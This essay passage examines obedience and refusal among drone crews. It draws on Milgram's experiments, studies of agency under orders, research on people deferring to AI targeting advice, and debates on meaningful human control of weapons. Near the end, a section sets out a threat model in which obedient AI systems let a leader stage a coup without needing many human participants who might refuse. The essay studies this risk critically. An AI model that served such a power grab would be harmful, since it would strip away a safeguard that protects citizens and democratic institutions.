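Far fewer people obeyed Milgram's experimenter when he left the room and gave his orders by telephone, where he could not see which switch the participant pressed. A Reaper crew's commander is also somewhere else, but a commander with a live feed can see whether the crew has fired the missile, so Milgram's result is weak evidence that crews find it fairly easy to disobey. The telephone version is closer to the situation of a small-drone operator whose video nobody else is watching. None of Milgram's variations had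 an experimenter who was far away but still watching, so they do not show how much pressure live video puts on a crew.

Obedience also fell as the learner came closer, but only once he was in the same room as the participant. Hearing him through the wall made almost no difference. A drone crew's position mixes these conditions. The crew is very far from the target but may see him in detail, while participants who only heard the learner could not see him at all. The crew does not hear the target, though, and he does not know they are there, so he never begs them to stop as Milgram's learner did.

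In *Technologically Facilitated Remoteness Increases Killing Behavior* (2017), Rutchick and colleagues had participants operate a machine that they believed was killing bugs. Participants tried to kill more bugs over a video link than when they were in the same room. This supports the idea that distance makes killing easier, even when people can see the target on camera. It is weak evidence about drone crews, because most people feel little for bugs, and the participants had not watched their targets for days, as drone crews can.

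Long surveillance may work against the effect of distance. In one variation, Milgram had participants bring a friend or relative to be the learner, and only three of 20 went to 450 volts. After a sensor operator has watched a man feed his goats for two days, the man is no longer quite a stranger, though he is not a friend either. Milgram did not test this kind of one-sided acquaintance.

The refusal of two colleagues had one of the largest effects on obedience. Two other teachers, who were actors, defied the experimenter, who then urged the participant to continue. Only four of 40 participants went on to the end. When the actors instead pressed the participant to obey, 29 of 40 did, slightly more than in the standard version. A relief crew that takes over from one that has refused is in a similar position to the participants whose colleagues refused. If drone crews reacted similarly, one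 open refusal could make the next more likely. But Milgram's participants had watched their colleagues refuse, whereas a relief crew might never hear about the earlier refusal.

Disagreement between two experimenters also reduced obedience, though with only 20 participants the true obedience rate could be anywhere from about 8 to 42 per cent. The participants heard both experimenters, but drone operators can only use a disagreement among their superiors if somebody tells them about it. At Uruzgan, a military lawyer advised against an air strike while a colonel pressed for action, and the helicopter crews who fired did not know about the advice or the pressure.

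Almost everyone continued when the participant read out words and another person gave the shocks. That role is closer to the work of a mission intelligence coordinator or an analyst than to that of a sensor operator. People in a supporting role may feel less to blame, but they may also reason, as a drone analyst could, that leaving would not help the victim because someone else would still be giving the shocks.

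When Milgram let participants choose the voltage themselves and gave no sign of which he preferred, only one in 40 went to the maximum. Most people, then, did not want to hurt the learner and did so because somebody kept telling them to. A pilot who has been cleared to fire also has a choice, but everyone on the radio expects the pilot to fire, so clearance falls somewhere between a free choice and an order.

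The authority's standing mattered less than many textbooks suggest. When Milgram moved the experiment from Yale to a dingy office in Bridgeport, 19 of 40 people still obeyed. When a man posing as another volunteer took charge and set the voltage, 11 of 20 did. Haslam and colleagues found that explicit instructions to continue mattered much more than who gave them, though they caution that their result on the authority's legitimacy may be unreliable. An experienced pilot might comply with a sergeant in a strike cell if the sergeant's instructions were firm enough.

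### What is wrong with Milgram's data

The experimenter in Milgram's experiments was supposed to use four set prompts when a participant hesitated. Tape recordings show that he often went well beyond them, so he had argued at length with some of the participants counted as obedient. Many participants also seem to have doubted that the shocks were real, and Milgram's notes suggest that some variations were hard to take seriously. If participants kept pressing the switches because they had seen through the experiment, their behavior is not evidence about obedience.

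*Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026) also criticises how Milgram designed the experiment. Archival research suggests that he adjusted the procedure until it produced high rates of compliance, and presented the work as a theoretical discovery only after journal editors had dismissed early versions as a mere demonstration. The paper accepts that the studies show that situations influence behaviour, but rejects broader conclusions about human nature.

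The standard version's 62.5 per cent is not a reliable estimate of the share of people, or of pilots, who will do terrible things on command. Comparisons between variations are more reliable because the basic procedure stayed the same, but they could still be misleading if the experimenter pushed harder in some variations than in others, or if participants found some less believable.

Researchers can no longer repeat the full procedure for ethical reasons. Many use a shortened version, devised by the psychologist Jerry Burger, that stops at the tenth switch, 150 volts. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) reports an experiment using this version in Poland with 80 people, who were told at least three times that they could leave and keep their payment. Of the 40 who only tested the learner, 36 pressed all ten switches, compared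 with 31 of the 40 who first taught him the material. The difference could be due to chance, but those who had taught him needed more prompting to continue.

The Polish result confirms that people will still keep giving shocks when a stranger in authority tells them to. It cannot show whether they would go to 450 volts, and the researchers had removed the learner's final demand to be let out.

### Obedience, awkwardness or agreement

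Psychologists disagree about why Milgram's participants continued, and each explanation suggests a different way to help a reluctant drone crew. Milgram proposed that people can enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes and no longer feel fully responsible. When he asked participants to divide up responsibility for the learner's suffering, those who had disobeyed assigned most of it to themselves, while those who had obeyed assigned only slightly more to the experimenter than to themselves. The theory seems to predict that obedient participants would assign more to the experimenter, but they answered after the experiment, when they had had time to blame themselves.

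Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam argue that Milgram's participants continued because they identified with science and wanted to help the experimenter, a view they call engaged followership. They point out that the first three prompts were polite requests and usually worked, while the fourth, which told participants they had no choice, led to refusal. If participants had simply been obeying orders, the fourth prompt should have worked best because it was the plainest order.

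Grzyb and Dolinski reject this. They argue that a polite request from a person in authority can still be a command, and that the fourth prompt contradicted an earlier promise that participants could leave whenever they liked. They also cite an experiment in which obedience was just as high when the supposed purpose was a marketing test. If participants had continued out of devotion to science, fewer should have done so for a marketing firm.

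The marketing result seriously weakens the claim that science was the cause participants believed in, although they might also cooperate with a company that was paying them. The Uruzgan crew believed in the strike, which gives some support from outside the laboratory to the view that drone crews comply because they believe in what they are doing. The remedy for a crew like that is better information about the target.

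The fourth prompt, "you have no choice", probably would not have the same effect in an air force. A volunteer knows that the statement is false, whereas a pilot who gets a direct order from a colonel knows that refusing it may be a crime.

A third explanation is that people found it too awkward to defy the experimenter to his face. Grzyb and Dolinski cite an analysis in which an average of 11 per cent of participants completed the experiment when they could stop without a direct clash, compared with 55 per cent when they could not. The variations differed in other ways too, so awkwardness may not explain the whole gap. But the finding is consistent with Campo's study, in which two crew members avoided killing by quietly arranging the schedule. If awkwardness keeps people from refusing, crews would hold back more often under procedures that let them stop a strike without an argument.

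### Who feels responsible when one person orders and another acts

Milgram counted how many people obeyed, but could not observe directly what an order did to them. The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar has tried to measure this with real shocks that are painful but mild. Her basic design uses two volunteers. One, the agent, presses a key that either shocks the other or does not, and earns five euro cents for each shock. In some rounds the agent chooses freely, and in others the experimenter gives an order each time.

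Caspar mainly measures the sense of agency, the feeling of causing one's own actions. People tend to overstate it when asked, so she measures it indirectly. A tone follows each key press after 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds, and the agent estimates the gap. People judge the gap to be shorter when they move voluntarily than when, for example, a magnetic pulse to the brain moves their finger, so a longer estimate suggests a weaker sense of agency. In one experiment in her first study of orders, agents' estimates averaged 367 milliseconds when they chose freely and 426 when they followed orders.

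In *Only giving orders?* (2018), Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard then tested whether the feeling of authorship passes to the person who gives the order. Thirty-six women, in groups of three, took turns as commander, agent and victim. Agents again judged the gap to be longer under orders (487 milliseconds) than when they chose freely (437). Commanders' estimates were about the same whether they gave the orders (477) or watched an agent choose (475). By this measure, neither the commander nor the agent felt like the author of a shock given under orders.

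Participants rated their own responsibility at 89 per cent when they acted freely, 41 per cent when they followed orders, and 82 per cent when they were in command. Commanders therefore reported feeling responsible, even though their time estimates resembled a spectator's. Participants also ordered slightly more shocks as commanders (31.6 out of 60) than they gave when acting freely (29.2).

A US strike similarly divides the decision and the act between a general and a pilot. But the pilot has to consent before firing and can call an abort, whereas Caspar's agents received only an instruction. The study also does not establish that people who feel less responsible are less likely to refuse, since the agents hardly ever refused.

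Many people in a drone operation, such as a JTAC who passes on a commander's approval, neither decide nor fire. In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022) tested this position with 48 volunteers, who either chose whether to order a shock or relayed the experimenter's order. A person or a simple robot then pressed the button. Volunteers rated their responsibility at 56 per cent when they relayed orders, 76 per cent when they commanded a person and 86 per cent when they commanded a robot. In a companion brain-scanning study, both intermediaries and commanders showed a weaker response to the victim's pain than people in an earlier experiment who had pressed the button themselves.

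In the robot experiment, commanders felt less responsible when a person carried out their order than when a robot did, which gives some reason to doubt that adding people to a strike adds control. The difference was about ten percentage points in their own ratings, and the orders concerned mild shocks given for a few cents. However, 13 of the 48 participants said they had sometimes disobeyed when relaying orders, ten of them to spare the victim, so being in a middle position does not rule out refusal.

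### Soldiers in the laboratory

Most of these volunteers were civilians, often students. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020) compared 38 first-year officer cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy with 39 civilian students. The civilians had a weaker sense of agency under orders than when they chose freely. The cadets' sense of agency was similarly weak in both cases. It made no difference whether a captain in uniform or a civilian scientist gave the orders.

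A second experiment compared first-year cadets with privates and with senior cadets who had trained for about five years and become lieutenants. Like the civilians, the senior cadets had a stronger sense of agency when they chose freely than when they followed orders. The privates did not, although they had served for about as long as the senior cadets. Caspar and colleagues suggest that taking orders weakens the sense of agency and that training officers to be accountable restores it.

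This finding is more relevant to drone crews than most findings are, because a Reaper's pilot is an officer and its sensor operator is enlisted. If the pattern held in the US Air Force, the sensor operator would feel less like the author of the strike than the pilot would, even when free to speak up. But the Belgian groups also differed in education, since the lieutenants had master's degrees and the privates needed only an elementary school certificate. The researchers also tested different people at each career stage instead of following the same people through training, so they could not establish that the training caused the difference.

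The researchers could not study refusal either, because almost nobody refused. In *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (2021), Caspar reports that only 27 of about 800 volunteers had disobeyed her orders, 21 of them to spare the victim. The volunteers faced no punishment and had little to gain by obeying. If so few people refuse under those conditions, the threat of a court-martial cannot be the only reason soldiers comply.

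A later experiment, *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* (Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues, 2025), compared 53 Belgian officer cadets with 56 civilians. The researchers needed some volunteers to refuse orders, but nobody did in pilot tests, apparently because volunteers thought that refusing would spoil the research. The researchers therefore added a short statement to the instructions saying that volunteers were not obliged to follow the orders and that the decision was theirs. In each of two sessions, the experimenter ordered 80 shocks to a person whose hand the volunteer could see on live video.

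With that permission, all 53 cadets refused at least once, and six refused more than 90 per cent of the orders to give a shock. The cadets refused less often than the civilians. In one session, 62 per cent of cadets refused at least a tenth of the time, against 75 per cent of civilians, and in the other the figures were 66 and 71 per cent. Five civilians repeatedly gave shocks that the experimenter had told them not to give, in order to earn more money, but no cadet did. Cadets with a stronger sense of agency tended to refuse more, though this is only a correlation.

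The increase from no refusals to many does not come from a controlled comparison, and some volunteers may have taken the statement as a hint that the researchers wanted them to refuse. Even so, the increase suggests that telling people explicitly that they may stop can make them much more likely to refuse. The American rule that anyone on the radio may call an abort gives crews a similar permission. They may be more willing to use it if their commanders repeat it before a mission than if they have only read it in a manual.

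We can learn much less about crews from the number of refusals. A cadet who refused gave up five cents, which would have gone to charity, and the orders came from a scientist who had no power over the cadet's career. The cadets also had no reason to think that the shocks did any good. A pilot who withholds fire may believe that friendly soldiers will die as a result, which is what the JTAC told the British pilot who would not shoot the farmer.

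### Reversing a judgement on a machine's advice

An operator may also give up a correct doubt because someone else seems to know better. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, studied this with a simulated drone task. They showed participants pictures of a drone strike's aftermath and of civilians, including children, and told them that mistakes would kill innocent people. Letting every target go would not prevent civilian deaths, because the surviving enemies would also kill civilians.

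In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which it had carried. A robot then gave its own opinion, having told participants beforehand that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. It had not analysed the photographs and disagreed at random in half the rounds. Participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

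The researchers ran the task with 135 students in a laboratory and 423 people online. When the robot disagreed, the students reversed their identification in 58 per cent of cases and the online participants in 67 per cent. Both groups reversed their decision on whether to kill about as often. The online participants were right 65 per cent of the time at first, but their accuracy fell to 41 per cent, worse than chance, in rounds where the robot disagreed. The robot's advice was random, so when it contradicted people who were usually right, it was usually wrong.

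A humanlike appearance made little difference. A machine that displayed its opinion only in a text box changed 65 per cent of answers, compared with 68 per cent for a talking humanoid. Initial confidence mattered more, averaging about 49 per cent among students who changed their answers and 66 per cent among those who did not. Participants were also less likely to change their minds if they had first seen civilians than if they had first seen enemies, so the robot was somewhat less likely to persuade them to kill than to persuade them not to.

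Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, but the participants had reason to defer to the robot. They were unsure, it seemed competent, and nobody told them after each round who had been right. A person who is 49 per cent confident and believes that an adviser is usually correct should change their answer. The participants' mistake was to assume without evidence that the robot was reliable. Drone crews can easily be in the same position when a customer or a targeting system identifies a man as a bomb-maker and they cannot check the source.

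The researchers stress that the task was otherwise unlike a real strike. It tested memory for symbols, and the participants were not military personnel. A Reaper crew may have hours to watch a target and can ask an analyst for a second opinion. The size of the effect is therefore a poor guide to how trained crews would behave. The experiment also had no human adviser for comparison, so it could not show whether people defer to machines in particular or to any adviser that sounds competent.

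*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) compared how robot and human assistants influenced 62 US military cadets. Each cadet worked on simulated command tasks with one or the other for three months, then had to choose how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. After the assistant advised them to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human changed their answers. The assistant then advised them to protect civilians instead, and 28 of those 30 changed their answers again.

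The cadets deferred to advice from either source, at least on a question with no right answer. Some may have changed their answers just because the researchers kept asking, since the study had no group that answered again without advice. But they were military trainees who knew their assistant well, and they were still easy to sway in both directions. A commander might be able to get a doubtful crew to agree to a strike just by giving them a reason, without ordering anything.

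*Who is controlling whom?* (Christen, Burri and colleagues, 2023) summarises two experiments that give little support to the idea that a human veto is enough to control a machine. In one, participants dealt with emergencies such as a drone carrying a bomb towards a stadium. Some made the decision after hearing a recommendation, and others could only veto a decision that an AI system or a human expert had already made. Both groups trusted the adviser about equally. They rated the AI as more capable than the human expert but less morally responsible.

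In the other experiment, participants watched the start of a simulated moon landing and predicted whether it would succeed. They were right 68 per cent of the time when a human was flying and 58 per cent when an AI was, and they did not notice that they were worse at judging the AI. A pilot's consent to weapon release is also a veto, and it is of little use against mistakes the pilot cannot recognise.

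Holbrook's participants could look at the final photograph for as long as they wanted, and most still deferred to the machine. Time pressure could make this worse. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* (2025) warns that a pilot supervising AI-enabled drones in combat might overlook a civilian aircraft in a rapidly produced list of targets. It links this risk to automation bias, the tendency to overestimate how reliable a machine's output is and to discount information that contradicts it.

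## Whether human control requires an operator who can refuse

Experiments on how often people refuse orders cannot settle how much freedom to refuse an operator must have before a weapon counts as under human control, because that depends on what the control is for. Some philosophers and lawyers want a person at the trigger who could still decide to spare the target. Researchers who study how armed forces plan attacks tend to want the organisation as a whole to make sound decisions, and care less about which member makes them. Others worry about the leader at the top, and want that leader to depend on the consent of many people.

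### The freedom not to pull the trigger

The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus argues in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (2022) that human agency in war consists in being able to refuse an order. He first made this argument in *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2018), where he described autonomous weapons as carrying out decisions that their programmers have already made.

Leveringhaus accepts that soldiers may kill enemy combatants, who have no moral claim against being attacked. But a permissible killing can still be undesirable. Many combatants die only because they were in the wrong place at the wrong time, and pity or mercy can be a good reason to let one of them go. Soldiers have often acted on such reasons, even under orders. Once an autonomous weapon has picked its target, it carries out its programming, so nobody can revise the decision to kill. Leveringhaus thinks this is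 a loss even if the weapon attacks only legitimate targets. Because the loss violates nobody's rights, he allows that saving enough lives could outweigh it.

In *Programmed to Obey* (2025), law professors Shany and Shereshevsky reach a similar view from the structure of the law. The law of armed conflict permits attacks on legitimate targets but never requires them, so soldiers and commanders are free to hold back. Shany and Shereshevsky assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons would obey the law at least as well as people do. They worry that such weapons would always use all the force the law allows against every target it allows.

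Shany and Shereshevsky value the choice itself, whether or not the motive is kind. They retell George Orwell's story of a man he did not shoot in the Spanish Civil War. The man was running along the top of a trench in full view, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands, and Orwell did not feel like shooting at him. In their view, human dignity includes both the soldier's ability to act on such an impulse, which makes him more than a part in a machine, and the targeted person's ability to hope that the outcome is still open. They concede that programmers might one day build a weapon that sometimes holds back, which would weaken their case.

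Both arguments against machines assume that a human in the machine's place would be free to hold fire. If a drone operator lacks that freedom, Leveringhaus's argument counts against the drone as well. He accepts this, writing that an operator's power to override a weapon may be "vanishingly small" and that many existing weapons would then be morally worse than people assume. In that case, his argument would be a reason to change how air forces treat Reaper crews, but not a reason to prefer a Reaper to an autonomous weapon.

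Shany and Shereshevsky avoid this result by requiring only a formal ability to choose, however strong the pressure on the person choosing. They point out that soldiers act under fear, hierarchy and peer pressure, and that courts still hold them criminally responsible. A Reaper pilot easily passes this test, because the missile stays on the aircraft until the pilot consents to its release.

The test is too easy to pass, because even a conscript whose officer will shoot him for disobeying has a formal ability to choose, and few people would call that a freedom worth preserving. The comparison with criminal responsibility is also weaker than it looks. Courts convict soldiers who obeyed manifestly unlawful orders, but the freedom at issue is the freedom to spare someone whom it would be lawful to kill. A pilot who spares such a person against a direct order risks prosecution, because American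 military law takes away most of the freedom that international law leaves. Only a pilot who has clearance to fire but no order to do so can hold fire as Orwell did.

Drones also change the argument from the target's side. The target usually does not know that a Reaper is overhead, so he is not hoping for mercy, and he benefits from a pilot's freedom to refuse only if the strike does not happen. If one pilot refuses and another takes the seat and fires ten minutes later, the first pilot has avoided taking part in the killing, which matters to him and perhaps to his health, but the target is still dead. Refusal alone is enough for an argument based on the agency of the person who fires, but an argument based on the hope of the person under attack requires that refusals sometimes prevent the strike.

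### Whether discretion also permits cruelty

Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, objects that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier who sees clearly and keeps his temper. Real soldiers get tired, frightened and angry. They can disobey an illegal order, but he thinks they obey far more often. He cites a monitoring project that listed 20 places where armed groups or states were deliberately killing more than 1,000 civilians a year.

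Heller also doubts that compassion saves many people. It cannot prevent a mistake about who the target is, and he quotes an estimate that such mistakes caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. He thinks compassion hardly matters for a drone operator, whose targets look like "little more than moving smudges on a video screen".

The description of the screen is hard to reconcile with what crews report, since some of them watched a man play with his children before they killed him. The point about mistakes is stronger, and it is consistent with the inquiries into Uruzgan, Sangin and Kabul. But an operator can catch a mistake without compassion, and a crew that is free to hold fire can also act on a doubt, as some of Campo's interviewees did.

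The number of massacres cannot show how often soldiers obey illegal orders, because it leaves out the killings that soldiers refused to carry out. A pilot who may refuse a shot still cannot take one without clearance, so more freedom to refuse would not have helped the Uruzgan crew kill anybody, however eager they were. An operator could still refuse out of cruelty, for instance by not firing on gunmen because they were about to attack a village he despised. This risk is real, but it is much narrower than the risk of letting operators kill at their own discretion.

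Heller suggests that engineers could build something like refusal into an autonomous weapon. It could reject any attack on a person it had identified as a civilian, and its designers could prevent a commander from overriding this. If ordered to shoot a woman on a bicycle, such a weapon might refuse more reliably than a frightened conscript. But it would not refuse to attack a farmer it had mistaken for a fighter. Its refusals would also depend on whoever controlled the software, who might work for the same government that gave the order.

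### Control by the whole organisation

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, set out to define it by looking at how armed forces already use weapons that nobody objects to. They arrived at three conditions:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
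2. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
3. Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and instructors have trained the operators, so that the operators can control it effectively.

To show what the conditions rule out, they describe a person in a room who fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light comes on. A human fires the weapon, but human control is "far from meaningful" because the person knows nothing about the target or the consequences.

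None of the three conditions explicitly includes the ability to refuse. The word "decisions" may imply it, since a person with only one permitted answer is hardly deciding. If the person in the room could see the target perfectly well but had to press the button whenever the light came on, they would no longer be ignorant in the way that bothers Horowitz and Scharre. Most people would probably still not say that this person was in control, though whoever operates the light might be.

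Horowitz and Scharre allow several people to share the decision to use lethal force. One person can choose the target and another release the weapon, each responsible for their own part. In close air support, they write, the main responsibility may rest with the controller on the ground. In their view, no single person needs all the information, but relying on others must not become "blind trust". They leave open whether meaningful control has to exist when a commander sets the rules of engagement, when an officer orders a particular attack, or each time somebody fires. Neither American policy nor the UN talks have settled this question.

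The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, proposed a stricter standard in 2014. A commander or operator would need full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate, and a means of quickly suspending or aborting the attack. Horowitz and Scharre reply that this standard would outlaw weapons that armies have used for thousands of years, such as the sling, whose stone cannot be recalled once released. A Reaper drone comes closer to meeting the standard than most weapons do, because its crew may watch for hours and can sometimes steer the missile away after launch. But because the wording is "commander (or operator)", a general who could watch the video feed and order an abort could satisfy the standard, even if the operator could not refuse to fire.

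Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who has taken part in targeting courses and exercises, argues that it is a mistake to look for human control in the cockpit. In a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, she describes an F-16 pilot who has to bomb a military compound on a cloudy, rainy night. Intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander have approved the target before take-off. The pilot flies to the area, and the bomb's computer suggests when to release it. The pilot presses the switch, and the bomb steers itself to the coordinates by satellite. The pilot never sees the compound or assesses whether the attack is lawful.

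Ekelhof concludes that control in an air mission is distributed among the people who set the objectives, choose the target, estimate the harm to civilians and fly the aircraft. The useful question is then whether the organisation controls its critical decisions. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, Ekelhof (2018) drew on conversations with more than fifty practitioners and wrote that intelligence personnel arguably do 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. By that estimate, a debate about the pilot's release of the weapon concerns a small part of the work.

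Lena Trabucco, a lawyer writing for the Modern War Institute, argues that human control also depends on the engineers who design a weapon. She imagines an AI-enabled Reaper that asks its operator to approve a strike on a vehicle within fifteen seconds. The operator is still thinking when the drone fires by itself, killing six civilians. Trabucco thinks it would be a mistake to ask only whether the operator had control, because designers had set the limits of the system's behaviour and a planner had allowed it to strike in remote areas without approval. The display matters too, since an operator who reads that the target is 95 per cent likely to be an enemy may answer differently from one who reads that there is a one-in-twenty chance it is not.

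Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) would replace the word "control" altogether. Their proposal, in *Meaningful Human Command*, is based on mission command, in which a commander explains an operation's purpose and limits and leaves subordinates to work out how to carry it out. They want to treat machines similarly. In their fictional example, a driverless vehicle is carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander has told it to report back before any detour that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour of 7 per cent and the radio link fails, but the vehicle takes the detour anyway because the soldier's life comes first. The commander approves when the message arrives later.

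Under mission command, a subordinate may depart from the letter of an instruction to serve its purpose. Many withheld shots fit this description. If the general wants a bomb-maker dead and no children hurt, a pilot who waits for a child to leave is doing what the general wants. But this freedom covers only how to carry out the mission, not whether it should happen. A pilot who thinks the bomb-maker should not be killed has no standing to refuse under this account, nor does one who thinks the boats in the Caribbean were not a lawful target for anyone.

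The organisational accounts describe modern air attacks better than accounts that focus on the one person who fires the weapon. But an organisation can be in full control of a crime. If Russian commanders planned the drone attacks on civilians in Kherson, as UN investigators concluded, then people made deliberate decisions at every stage, and the attacks did not lack human involvement. That may be enough for someone who wants human control only to keep a state answerable for its weapons, but protecting people from bad orders requires at least one person in the chain who can refuse an order and prevent it from being carried out.

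Distributing control can also separate the people who have relevant knowledge from those with the authority to act on it. At Uruzgan, the analyst and the lawyer who had doubts could not stop the helicopters, and the captain who approved the attack had not heard from either of them.

This does not mean that the operator must always have a veto. Ekelhof's F-16 pilot, who sees only cloud, would have little basis for refusing. A Reaper crew that has watched a house for two days may know things that nobody else in the chain knows, and is the last to look before the missile is fired. The more operators can see, the stronger the case for letting them refuse. Heller instead prefers what the engineer M. L. Cummings calls meaningful human certification, in which people check in advance, when they have time and are not under stress, that the target is lawful and that the weapon can hit it. This would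 suit the compound in the rain, but a check made the day before cannot take account of a child who comes round the corner.

### Dependence on many people

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give a political argument for keeping people in the chain of command. A leader who wants to seize power illegally has always needed soldiers to control the streets and officials to run the ministries. Any of them may refuse, and a leader who expects enough refusals may never try. If AI systems could do the same work, the leader would no longer need all those people.

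This argument requires only that the leader needs many operators and cannot be sure they will obey. The operators need not be merciful or well informed. A single pilot's refusal hardly affects the argument, which depends on whether enough people would refuse to make a whole campaign impossible.

Drone crews provide less of this protection than infantry do. Holding down a hostile city takes thousands of soldiers, who stand close to the crowd and may have relatives in it. Killing a dozen opposition politicians with missiles could take a handful of crews. Campo's sample implies that the United States had roughly 2,800 Predator and Reaper crew members in about 2014. If 95 per cent of them refused to take part in a coup, 140 would remain, enough for 70 crews if pilots and sensor operators were equal in number. They could keep more than 20 aircraft in the air around the clock, with three crews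 a day for each, but only until the crews needed a day off.

Those patrols would also need mechanics, technicians and analysts. Holder and colleagues gave a figure of up to 200 people per patrol, which makes the operation look more dependent on many people. Most of them cannot refuse a particular strike, because they do not know about it when they load the missile or repair the satellite link. But they could stop work if they learned what the aircraft were doing, and a few hundred willing pilots and sensor operators could not maintain the fleet alone. On this argument, the mechanics may be a more important safeguard than the pilots.

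Selection weakens the safeguard further. An air force has good reasons to take people off strike missions if they cannot bear to kill, both for their own sake and for the troops who rely on them. The operators who remain are more willing to kill, even if nobody is planning a coup. Still, a pilot who is willing to kill a Taliban commander might be appalled by an order to kill a senator. A leader could learn little from ordinary selection about who would obey that order, and asking around would be dangerous. A leader who had years to promote loyal people could learn much more.

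People who obey orders can still disclose what they saw, as witnesses to Talon Anvil's strikes did, and that possibility may restrain a leader who does not fear refusals. A leader who used a few trusted crews and kept the video from everyone else would remove most of the witnesses and potential refusers. The leader would still have to keep those crews loyal, which a machine that obeyed whoever held the password would not require. A few selected operators limit a leader somewhat, but that limit is much closer to what an obedient machine would impose than to what a conscript army would.

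### Veto, replacement and delay: an illustration

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on whether a commander needs particular people or can replace them. Suppose three people could be involved in a strike, and each would refuse with a probability of 0.3, whatever the others did.

Suppose three people each have a 30 per cent chance of refusing to take part in a strike, independently of one another. If the strike needs all three, it goes ahead only when none of them refuses. The chance of that is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34 per cent, so refusals block the strike 66 per cent of the time. If any one of them can carry it out and the commander asks them in turn, refusals block it only when all three refuse, and the chance of that is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 per cent.

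A commander might instead pick three loyal operators, who each refuse with a probability of 0.05. If the strike needs all three, they block it 14 per cent of the time. If they can replace one another, they block it only when all three refuse, which happens about 0.01 per cent of the time, or once in 8,000 strikes. Picking loyal operators therefore cuts the chance of a block to about a fifth of what it was when all three are needed, and to almost zero when they are replaceable.

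A Reaper strike combines the two arrangements, because it needs a pilot, a sensor operator and a controller together, and the commander may be able to replace each of them. If there are three candidates for each post and each candidate has a 0.3 probability of refusing, the strike is blocked only when all three candidates for at least one post refuse, which happens 7.9 per cent of the time. Adding more posts therefore does little to restrain a commander who has spare people for every post.

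The calculation so far treats each refusal as independent, which is unrealistic because everyone is watching the same video. If the three people always agreed, they would block 30 per cent of strikes under either arrangement. For a case in between, suppose that each person has a 0.55 probability of refusing the half of strikes that look bad and a 0.05 probability of refusing the half that look fine. The average is still 0.3, but three people with vetoes now block 53 per cent of strikes, and three replacements block 8.3 per cent. Compared with independent refusals, shared judgement means that vetoes block fewer strikes and replacements block more. It also concentrates the refusals where they belong, since the replacements block 17 per cent of the strikes that look bad and almost none of the others.

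Refusals may also spread, as they did among Milgram's participants. Suppose the first operator refuses with probability 0.3, and the probability rises to 0.6 for the second, who learns of the first refusal, and to 0.8 for the third. All three then refuse, blocking the strike, in 14 per cent of cases. If the commander keeps the first refusal quiet and picks two loyal replacements, the chance of blocking the strike falls to less than 0.1 per cent.

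These figures apply only if the target stays where he is until a replacement operator is ready. If he drives away before then, one refusal is enough to stop the strike. The table adds this possibility to the independent case with three operators.

| Arrangement | Strikes blocked if each refuses with probability 0.3 | Strikes blocked if each refuses with probability 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| The strike needs all three | 66% | 14% |
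| They replace one another and the target stays | 2.7% | 0.01% |
| They replace one another, with an even chance each time that the target leaves first | 18% | 2.6% |
| They replace one another, but the target always leaves first | 30% | 5% |

If operators are loyal, refusal is about 200 times as effective when the target has a 50% chance of leaving during the delay as when the target stays. Delay therefore increases the effect of a replaceable operator's refusal more than any plausible change in their courage would. The operator may not need to refuse openly, because asking to check the identification again can cause the same delay without breaking any law.

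Commanders can shorten the delay caused by an operator's refusal to the time it takes to change seats by keeping a second qualified pilot in the building. A superior watching the live video can call for that pilot before anyone has refused. Even a longer delay may not prevent a strike, because many targets stay in one place, such as a man asleep in his own house, who will probably still be there when the next crew arrives.

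### The case for discipline

The illustration counts all blocked strikes equally, but some of the people operators spare will go on to kill. Heller makes this point with an incident at Anzio, Italy, in the Second World War that the philosopher Michael Walzer had treated as an example of decency. British soldiers saw a German wandering about, unaware that he was in their sights. They debated whether to shoot him and decided to scare him away. Their sergeant said they should have killed him, because he would now tell his friends exactly where the British trenches were.

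The soldiers at Anzio, like Orwell in Spain, would have shared the consequences of their mercy, but a drone crew does not. If a pilot in Nevada wrongly decides that a man with a rifle is a farmer, friendly forces on the ground may die, while the pilot is in no danger. The British controller who told a Reaper pilot that "brothers" would die was at least right about who bore the risk.

The commander may also know more. An operator may see a man mending a bicycle, while the commander has read intercepted calls in which the man discusses detonators. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that commanders request 100 strikes and are wrong about ten of the targets. Crews with a veto stop six of the ten mistaken strikes, but also nine of the 90 sound ones, sparing six innocent people and nine dangerous ones. Whether the veto does more good than harm depends on what the nine do next and on how many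 bystanders each strike would have killed. If the commanders had been wrong about 40 targets, crews with the same error rates would have stopped 24 mistaken strikes and only six sound ones. Letting operators overrule commanders thus makes most sense in forces whose commanders choose targets badly or criminally, but those commanders are also the least likely to allow it.

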